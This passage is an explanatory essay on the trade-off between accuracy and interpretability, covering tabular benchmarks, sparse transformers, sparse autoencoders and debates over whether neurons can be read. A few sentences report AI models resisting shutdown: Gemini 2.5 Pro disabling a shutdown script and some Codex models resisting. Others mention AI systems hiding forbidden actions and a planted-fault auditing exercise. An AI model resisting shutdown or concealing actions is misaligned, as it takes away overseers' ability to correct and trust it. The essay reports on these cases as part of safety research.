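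INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, published by the business school INSEAD, applies a stricter standard to readable models. It describes white boxes as models with a few simple rules or a limited number of parameters, and suggests that people can follow only about seven rules. On almost 70% of the nearly 100 data sets compared, a white box could replace a black box with no loss of accuracy. On the rest, the white box was less accurate. The article advises companies to build a white box first and use it as a benchmark, to find out whether a black box would be more accurate on their own problem. This advice is easy to follow, and it would also produce the evidence that Rudin wants from anyone who introduces a black box.

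### How large the gap is

The most informative comparison is *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, very small data sets, and data sets not originally meant for prediction, among others. Few of the very small ones were recent. Since small data sets favour simple models, older benchmarks may have made readable models look better than they would on a typical modern problem.

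The 51 data sets include credit, insurance, bankruptcy and medical problems. Erickson and colleagues tried up to 200 settings for most models and also averaged the predictions of several tuned versions. They scored the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

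Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A difference of 400 points means the stronger model should win about ten times out of eleven.

A rating shows how often a model wins but not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability". This is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the model's, averaged over all the data sets. The last column of the table below shows what it would mean for an invented yes-or-no problem on which the best method has an AUC of 0.900.

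| Model | Elo | Improvability | AUC in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% | 0.893 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% | 0.891 |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 0.883 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 0.882 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 0.856 |

Comparing LightGBM with the EBM comes close to isolating how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. Both add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the others. LightGBM's trees can each combine any number of features, whereas an EBM's trees can use only one or two. LightGBM is 240 points ahead, so it should beat the EBM about 80% of the time. The difference in error size is more modest, at 0.008 of AUC in the example. The linear model is much further behind.

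The EBM also did slightly better than the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. So a hospital that replaced a random forest with an EBM could expect, on average, to lose no accuracy.

The neural networks in TabArena had very different ratings. One with default settings scored 1009, well below the EBM, while RealMLP scored 1569 after tuning and averaging. A study that compared a GAM with "a neural network" could therefore find either one ahead, depending on which network it used. This may partly explain why the systematic review found no consistent winner.

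TabArena probably didn't treat the EBM unfairly. The EBM's developers helped choose its settings, and the benchmark let it run past the one-hour limit that applied to other models. Averaging makes the EBM's result a little flattering, because several EBMs are harder to read than one. Without averaging, a tuned EBM scored 1236.

However, the benchmark gives every model the same fixed features, so it can't measure the benefit Rudin found in the manhole project, where engineers who could understand the model helped improve the data. Crook and colleagues doubt that this benefit is always available, since some useful patterns are too intricate for anyone to turn into features by hand.

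An average over 51 data sets is also a poor guide to the gap on any one of them, so a lender or a court has to measure the gap on its own data. EBMs had the lowest error of any model on two of the 51. In predicting whether drivers will accept a coupon, however, Wang and Lin's best fully readable model was almost ten percentage points less accurate than the best black box. Three short rules predicted rearrest in Broward County as well as a random forest did.

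### Pretrained tabular models

The strongest black boxes for small and medium tables have changed since 2025. A conventional model learns from one table only, whereas TabPFN, a neural network made by Prior Labs, trains in advance on a huge number of artificial tables and learns how features and answers tend to be related. A user gives it a new table with known answers, together with the cases to predict, and it fills in the missing answers without further training.

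Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena ratings of 10 June 2026. TabPFN-3 had 1673 points, LightGBM 1433, the EBM 1272 and the linear model 962. The best single model was 401 points ahead of the EBM, up from 277 a year earlier. By the Elo formula, the EBM should now beat the leader about one time in eleven, down from one in six.

The two years are not strictly comparable, because a model's rating depends partly on which other models are included. The EBM's gap to LightGBM shrank from 240 to 161 points in the same period, although neither is a new kind of model. But newer models have almost certainly widened the EBM's gap to the top-rated models. In May 2026 *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that a version that does extra computation for each prediction was more than 200 points ahead of every model outside the TabPFN family. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the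 next release, in September, was 130 points ahead of AutoGluon, a system that combines many tuned models, and took a fifth of the time. By then, all of the top ten entries on TabArena were pretrained models or automated systems like AutoGluon.

These models are also harder to interpret than the black boxes they replaced. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and each prediction also depends on the whole table the user supplied. To understand why a loan was refused, an applicant would have to consider both the network and the records of every past borrower in the table.

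Their lead is less secure on the kinds of data that matter most for high-stakes decisions. TabArena splits each data set at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) instead chose the split to match how people would use the model. For example, a bank investigating old transactions for fraud can test its model on a random sample of them, but to stop fraud as it happens, it should test on transactions later than any in the training data. A hospital that plans to use a model from elsewhere needs it tested on data from a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

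The benchmark used 142 data sets. Pretrained models led on small tables and random splits, and were competitive when tested on later data in tables with up to 100,000 training rows. Conventional trees and neural networks still did better when the test data came from new groups, such as an unseen hospital, or when the table was very large. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps and closed those for new groups and later data in tables of up to 100,000 rows.

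The conventional models that did best on new hospitals were also black boxes, so these results don't show that readable models do better there. The only readable model tested was linear, and an EBM might have done better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested readable models on data that differed from their training data by holding out a quarter of the range of target values for testing. EBMs and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking, while ordinary decision trees fell. Comparing EBMs with pretrained models on unseen hospitals would be more useful than another comparison on random splits.

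### When the cost is unavoidable

Some kinds of readable model can't solve certain problems, however well people design them. One example is finding the parity of ten random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the answer is "yes" if the number of ones is odd.

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 leaves (end points) to get every case right. If a path tested only nine bits, flipping the untested bit would change the correct answer but not the prediction, because the case would still reach the same leaf. Every path must therefore test all ten bits, and each of the $2^{10} = 1024$ possible combinations needs its own leaf.

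An additive model does even worse. Write the answer as $y = +1$ for odd and $y = -1$ for even, and let the model's score be

$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{10}(x_{10})$$

A positive score favours "odd", and a score of zero means a probability of 50%. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which is high when the model is confident and wrong. The curve of this loss never falls below its tangent at zero, so

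$$\log(1 + e^{-ys}) \ge \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}ys$$

We can average both sides over all 1,024 combinations. Whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, the total is odd in exactly half of the cases, so the average of $y f_1(x_1)$ is zero. The same is true for every other term in the score. The average loss therefore can't be lower than $\log 2$, which is what a model gets by predicting 50% for everyone, and any other additive model does worse.

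An EBM with curves for pairs of bits would also predict 50%, because the answer is still odd half the time when two bits, or as many as nine, are known.

Yet anyone can learn the rule "count the ones and see whether the total is odd". The proof concerns trees and sums of curves, and a different kind of readable model can express the pattern in one line. This helps only if somebody thinks to count the ones. Someone choosing between the usual readable methods could conclude that the bits contain no information about the answer.

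Real tabular data rarely contains interactions as extreme as parity, but milder ones occur whenever the effect of one feature depends on several others at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs sacrifice accuracy for interpretability on data sets dominated by such interactions, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data in general.

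Mathematicians have calculated how much performance one readable clustering method can lose in the worst case. Clustering divides cases into $k$ groups of similar ones. The version called k-medians gives each group a centre and seeks the smallest sum of distances from all the cases to their centres. The division with the smallest sum may have boundaries that mix many features. A readable alternative is a decision tree with $k$ leaves, one for each group, in which every question compares one feature with a threshold. A shop could then tell a customer, "You are in this group because you are under 40 and spend more than €200 a month."

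In 2020 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues asked how much this restriction can cost. Anupam Gupta and colleagues gave a nearly complete answer for k-medians in 2023, with distance measured by adding up the differences in each feature. They proved that some tree always satisfies

$$\frac{\text{cost of the tree's groups}}{\text{cost of the best groups}} \le 1 + \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

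With two groups, the readable tree's clustering cost is at most twice that of the best division. With ten groups it is at most 3.8 times as high, however many cases and features there are. For some data sets with $k$ groups, every such tree has a cost nearly $\ln k$ times that of the best division, so for large $k$ no other method could improve the guarantee by much. These limits describe the worst possible data, and the ratio for an ordinary customer database could be close to 1. It is rare to be able to state, before seeing any data, how much readability can raise the cost at most.

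### Language and images

No short, readable model of language performs nearly as well as a large neural network. The simplest candidate, a table of how often each word follows any given word, would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Anyone could understand a single entry, but the table would ignore everything before the previous word, so it couldn't finish a sentence sensibly.

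Crook and colleagues use the history of feature design to argue against Rudin. For decades, researchers designed features for images and text by hand or used general methods to extract simple ones, but neither approach worked well enough on complex tasks. Performance improved greatly when networks with many parameters began to learn their own features, even in language, where people already have a deep intuitive understanding of the problem. Crook and colleagues conclude that some fields probably contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn.

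This argument rests on past failures, and somebody could still succeed. But many able researchers failed over decades, which is a better reason for doubt than losses on a few benchmarks. The doubt is also consistent with Rudin's claim about simple models, which she limits to noisy tabular data.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* maintains that researchers have designed many interpretable networks for images that don't sacrifice accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. Its examples include concept bottlenecks and networks that compare parts of pictures. Because these designs are only partly readable, they are good evidence that a grey box can match a black box's accuracy on images, but not that a white box can.

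### A language model made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with nearly all their weights equal to zero. A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one unit affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, "dense" network, each unit affects many others, and one concept can be spread over many units.

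The models were trained on Python code, and each began as a dense network. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each part of the network were set to zero. The number of weights kept was gradually reduced, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models twenty simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform it to a set standard. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the particular input.

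The circuits in sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. The one for quotation marks has only nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the text, the model uses the first unit to find where the quotation began, and copies the value of the second to choose the closing mark.

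Removing the few units in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, but removing everything else did not. These results are better evidence than a plausible explanation of what the units do.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Studying the circuit had revealed a weakness in ordinary models that a benchmark score would not have shown.

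Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but required more computing power. Readable tabular models can also need extra computing, though on a far smaller scale. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method. Tabular models need this extra computing only during training, and the finished tree is quick to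 use, whereas a sparse transformer needs extra computing for every word it produces.

The sparse models are not white boxes either. Explaining each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. The units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses only a few of them. In circuits for more complicated tasks, some units still served several purposes.

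*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, continued this work by testing whether a single weight can have a meaning of its own. It covered a sparse model trained on code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models appeared to be individually interpretable, far more than in the dense models. In Lipton's terms, this brings the sparse models closer to being decomposable. They are still not simulatable, because a person can't work through millions of weights to reach a prediction, even after understanding many of them individually.

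Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two. They found a unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and changed it from double to single. When they used a bridge to apply this change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both were preliminary tests on a small four-layer model. If the method works on larger models, a company could keep the accuracy of its dense model and train a sparse one only to study a particular behaviour, such as deception.

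## Whether a large neural network can be fully understood

The grey-box position assumes that nobody will fully understand an ordinary large network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside neural networks, disagree about whether this is true. Explaining one circuit in OpenAI's sparse models took about a day, and those models are tiny compared with the ones people use.

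According to Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude language models, researchers would succeed if they could break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, find out what each one does and how they interact, and use this to reason about the behaviour of the entire network. To understand the network fully, they would have to do this without leaving anything important unexplained. For a network that assesses loans, they would have to show how a missed payment leads to a refusal, and also that no other part of the network, such as one that reacts to foreign surnames, can change the answer. The second is harder to show because it requires knowing about all the parts.

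Researchers have worked out how large neural networks produce some small pieces of behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits. When he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number, by hand.

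### Five concepts in two neurons

Neurons, the simple units that each compute one activation, are the natural components to start with. Early results in image networks were encouraging. For example, one neuron detected cars based on whether wheel detectors were active lower in the image. But other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

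Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures appear in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

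The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. A similar example with all the numbers filled in places the concepts at equal angles around a circle:

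| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Train | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer scores each concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adding the products. If the input contains only a dog, the score is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "train", and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out only "dog".

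If the input contains both a dog and a heart, their activations add up to 0.19 on neuron A and 0.59 on neuron B. The score for "apple" is then 0.62, while the scores for "dog" and "heart" are 0.19, so the network wrongly detects an apple. Such errors are rare if most concepts are absent most of the time, so sharing neurons between concepts does more good than harm in a network with too few neurons. But neuron A is positive for dogs, apples and trains, so someone studying it would learn little.

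### Separating the mixture

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations $a$ from the original network and rewrites it as amounts $f_1, \dots, f_m$ of many possible features. (A feature here is a concept inside the network, not an input such as age.) It then rebuilds the activations from those amounts:

$$\hat{a} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

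Here $d_i$ is the pattern of activations that stands for feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. No amount can be negative. Training looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda (f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one input even though the autoencoder has far more features than the network has neurons. In the example, the patterns would ideally be the five rows of the table, and the activations 1 and 0 would be represented by "dog" alone. Researchers or another AI system then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

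Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behavior and is not just a plausible label. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

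The rebuilt activations also leave something out. To measure how much, researchers can put them back into the original network and see how much its loss rises when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated the damage in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, a language model usually predicted only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

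More common measures made the same autoencoders look much better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and each tenfold increase in training compute lowers it by 0.2. If an autoencoder raises the loss to 2.3, the model performs only as well as one trained with about 3% of the compute. Researchers often compared the autoencoder's loss with the loss after replacing the layer's activations with zeros. If that loss is 10, they could report that the autoencoder recovers 7.7 of a possible 8.0 points, or 96%.

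Bushnaq's figures are rough because they extrapolate from general curves relating loss to compute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed true but that finding the right curve for a model is quite hard. The estimate also describes the autoencoders of 2024, and researchers have since found designs with smaller errors. Some have turned to other tools, such as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues' *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which translate activations into text. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described them as a valuable tool.

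### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts affect each other weakly. Meteorologists predict rain without following each molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing each neuron.

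Hendrycks and Hiscott make an argument about length similar to Sarkar's. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, they say, somebody could probably have built a far smaller model instead.

A paragraph is a very demanding standard, however. A surgeon can't hold all of human anatomy in mind, but she can look up the part she needs. An account of a neural network could similarly fill a library that people or other AI systems search when they have a question. In Lipton's terms, the argument shows that a large network will never be simulatable, but it could still be decomposable.

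Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation of a large model keeps the main patterns and leaves out the rare cases, but the model needs much of its complexity for cases that no simple rule can settle. As with the 90% faithful explanation of a lender's model, the errors may fall where people most need the explanation, because the strangest requests are often the dangerous ones.

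The field's record also made Hendrycks and Hiscott pessimistic. A 2020 paper, for example, found that one method's saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that the problem is much wider, since sparse autoencoders and even some experiments that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

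The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. If a scan covers 10,000 spots and each has a one in a thousand chance of appearing active by accident, about ten will. An autoencoder with millions of features gives researchers millions of opportunities to find something that looks meaningful. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious comparison, because an explanation that fits it equally well does not show what the trained network learned.

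Hendrycks still wants people to study what happens inside models, but from the top down. He favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for instance to make a model more honest. This gives people some control without fully understanding the network, much as proponents of the grey-box view recommend.

### Two laboratories change course

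Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that they had given up this aim to work on problems whose solutions could soon make AI safer. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting over many steps in complicated settings.

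They were disappointed with sparse autoencoders after testing them on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor when they tried to make a model forget particular information. They had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' accuracy without knowing how accurate an autoencoder needed to be for any purpose.

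Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models internally distinguish people and places they have information about from those they don't. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders for exploration, but advise researchers who already know what they are looking for to collect examples of it instead.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote before acting) and attributed the behaviour to confusion between two conflicting instructions. When they stated that shutdown took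 priority over everything else, the model always complied. But other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest. This is close to Hendrycks's worry about exceptions. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more time and money could change this, though Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

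Anthropic tried to understand networks completely for longer, but on 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had also moved away from that goal. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons for changing priorities are about urgency. AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Newer models could also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which made the method that worked on Gemini less reliable. These would be good reasons for the change even if full understanding were certain to arrive in 20 years. The two decisions show where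 experienced researchers expect quick results, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run.

### An MRI for AI

Amodei made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research in April 2025. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would offer a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He compared this method to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

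Amodei wanted such a scan mainly to detect deception. He wrote that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. A scan would not depend on the model's honesty. He also described an exercise in which one group of researchers deliberately put a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

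But a scanner that detects most problems would fall well short of full understanding. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing what every cell is doing, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI scan can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They too would welcome an MRI for AI, provided people didn't expect it to explain everything. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true even if they are right that a complete account is unattainable.

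### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay challenges the reason researchers gave up on neurons. It starts with InceptionV1, the image network where they first saw the problem. When Cammarata originally studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. After the network was retrained with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the earlier confusion on a design that made the later layers overflow and on weak tools for studying them.

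He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should instead have represented unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

The original example of superposition has a similar problem, according to Cammarata, who helped to find it in 2019. In that circuit, the signal from a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. The network would be storing the car there only if a later neuron read the combination back out, as the next layer does in the example with dogs and apples. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

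Cammarata's main figure comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each side separately as a "pole". About 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Counting poles makes the result look a little better than counting neurons would. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main function, independently of the other pole, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons.

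The figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Another detected the letters "iy" early in training, then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this kind of expansion to related concepts as one understandable job, but a stricter judge might count two or three. He calls the audit preliminary and the percentage a "broad pointer".

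### Testing the neurons

A few weeks later, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic.

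They then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. It predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Switching the neuron off had made the network's predictions worse, and using the predicted strong activations in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
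3. It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive, because a description that only fitted old examples would be unlikely to achieve it. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but would also pick out about 5,000 on which it doesn't.

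Elsewhere, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. That removes one reason to train an autoencoder as a second network, which introduces errors.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's alignment research, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John".

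This works because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

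These results seriously weaken the claim that neurons are too mixed up to interpret. They do not rule out superposition, and nobody has yet independently repeated Cammarata's audit.

### From readable neurons to understood behaviour

Understanding each neuron separately is not enough to understand the whole network. Suppose researchers find a neuron in a medical model that responds to asthma. To find out whether the model has learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, they still have to trace how that neuron affects other neurons, and how those affect the answer. The neuron may also affect the answer through more than one path. Asthma could raise the predicted risk for most patients but lower it for a few, and researchers who traced only some of the paths could miss this.

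The number of neurons involved is large and grows with the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each token if the loss was to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
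|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading descriptions of the neurons behind a single token, at one second per neuron, would take almost four hours for the smallest Gemma and more than three days for the largest. The reader would still miss part of the computation, as the 2.9% rise in the loss shows. On the invented scale used earlier, with a loss of 2.0, that rise would be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute.

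These counts include everything the model needs to predict well, such as grammar and punctuation. A researcher with a specific question can ignore most of it, as in the Dallas example. The figures are therefore strong evidence against being able to read a whole large model line by line, but not against being able to answer one question about it at a time.

However, answers to single questions have sometimes not held up when researchers changed the inputs. AI Frontiers describes work from 2023 in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons no longer performed it as well, so other parts of the network must also have been involved. In another case, from 2021, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern,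 but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of sentences.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about Goodfire's tests. Safety researchers mainly want to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has seen before. A description based on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on a puzzle whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt, or on a prompt written to get around its safeguards. The post proposes a simple minimum: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Nearly everyone can guess that a question about Dallas will produce "Austin", so a circuit that predicts it has not yet passed this test.

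Neurons have been fairly useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This usually worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find habits that researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge only hid it, which someone testing only the model's answers could have missed.

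In all of these cases, the researchers looked for something specific and did not need to account for the rest of the model. Their success supports the idea that partial understanding is useful. Full understanding would also let researchers show that a model has no other hidden behaviors, but these cases provide little evidence about whether anyone could do that.

### Impossible, not yet, or not in time

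Nobody has proved that full understanding is impossible. A full account would be too long for one person to keep in mind, even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, but a searchable account that leaves out nothing important may still be possible. Whether it is depends on the long tail of exceptions. If most of them are combinations of readable parts, as Cammarata's results suggest, researchers could in principle work through them. If many are accidents of training that no shorter description captures, the account would be little more than a copy of the weights.

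It is easier to show that large neural networks are not yet fully understood than that they never can be. Nobody has a complete account of any leading language model, and the researchers who tried hardest to produce one have turned to other work. But their reasons predate some of the recent evidence. DeepMind's team changed course almost a year before the Goodfire papers, after struggling with autoencoders, which were justified mainly by the belief that neurons were unreadable. If neurons are readable after all, some of the disappointment was with autoencoders rather than with the goal of full understanding.

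Time may matter more than either. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He forecast an MRI for AI between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Each new model also needs its own study. If a full account took three years and companies replaced their models every six months, hardly anyone would still be using a model by the time researchers had explained it.

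AI agents might shorten that delay. They already wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's experiments, and Cammarata hopes they will test explanations on a much larger scale. But a hospital deciding this year whether to use a language model will have to choose with only part of the model explained, and find some other way to check the rest.

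## Whether explanations help people, and when they are owed

People ask for explanations of a model's predictions for two main reasons. One is to make better decisions. A doctor who can see why a model predicts sepsis might notice that it relied on a faulty reading and ignore the prediction. The other is to respect the person the decision affects. Someone who is denied a loan may deserve to know why, even if explaining it doesn't improve the accuracy of any predictions.

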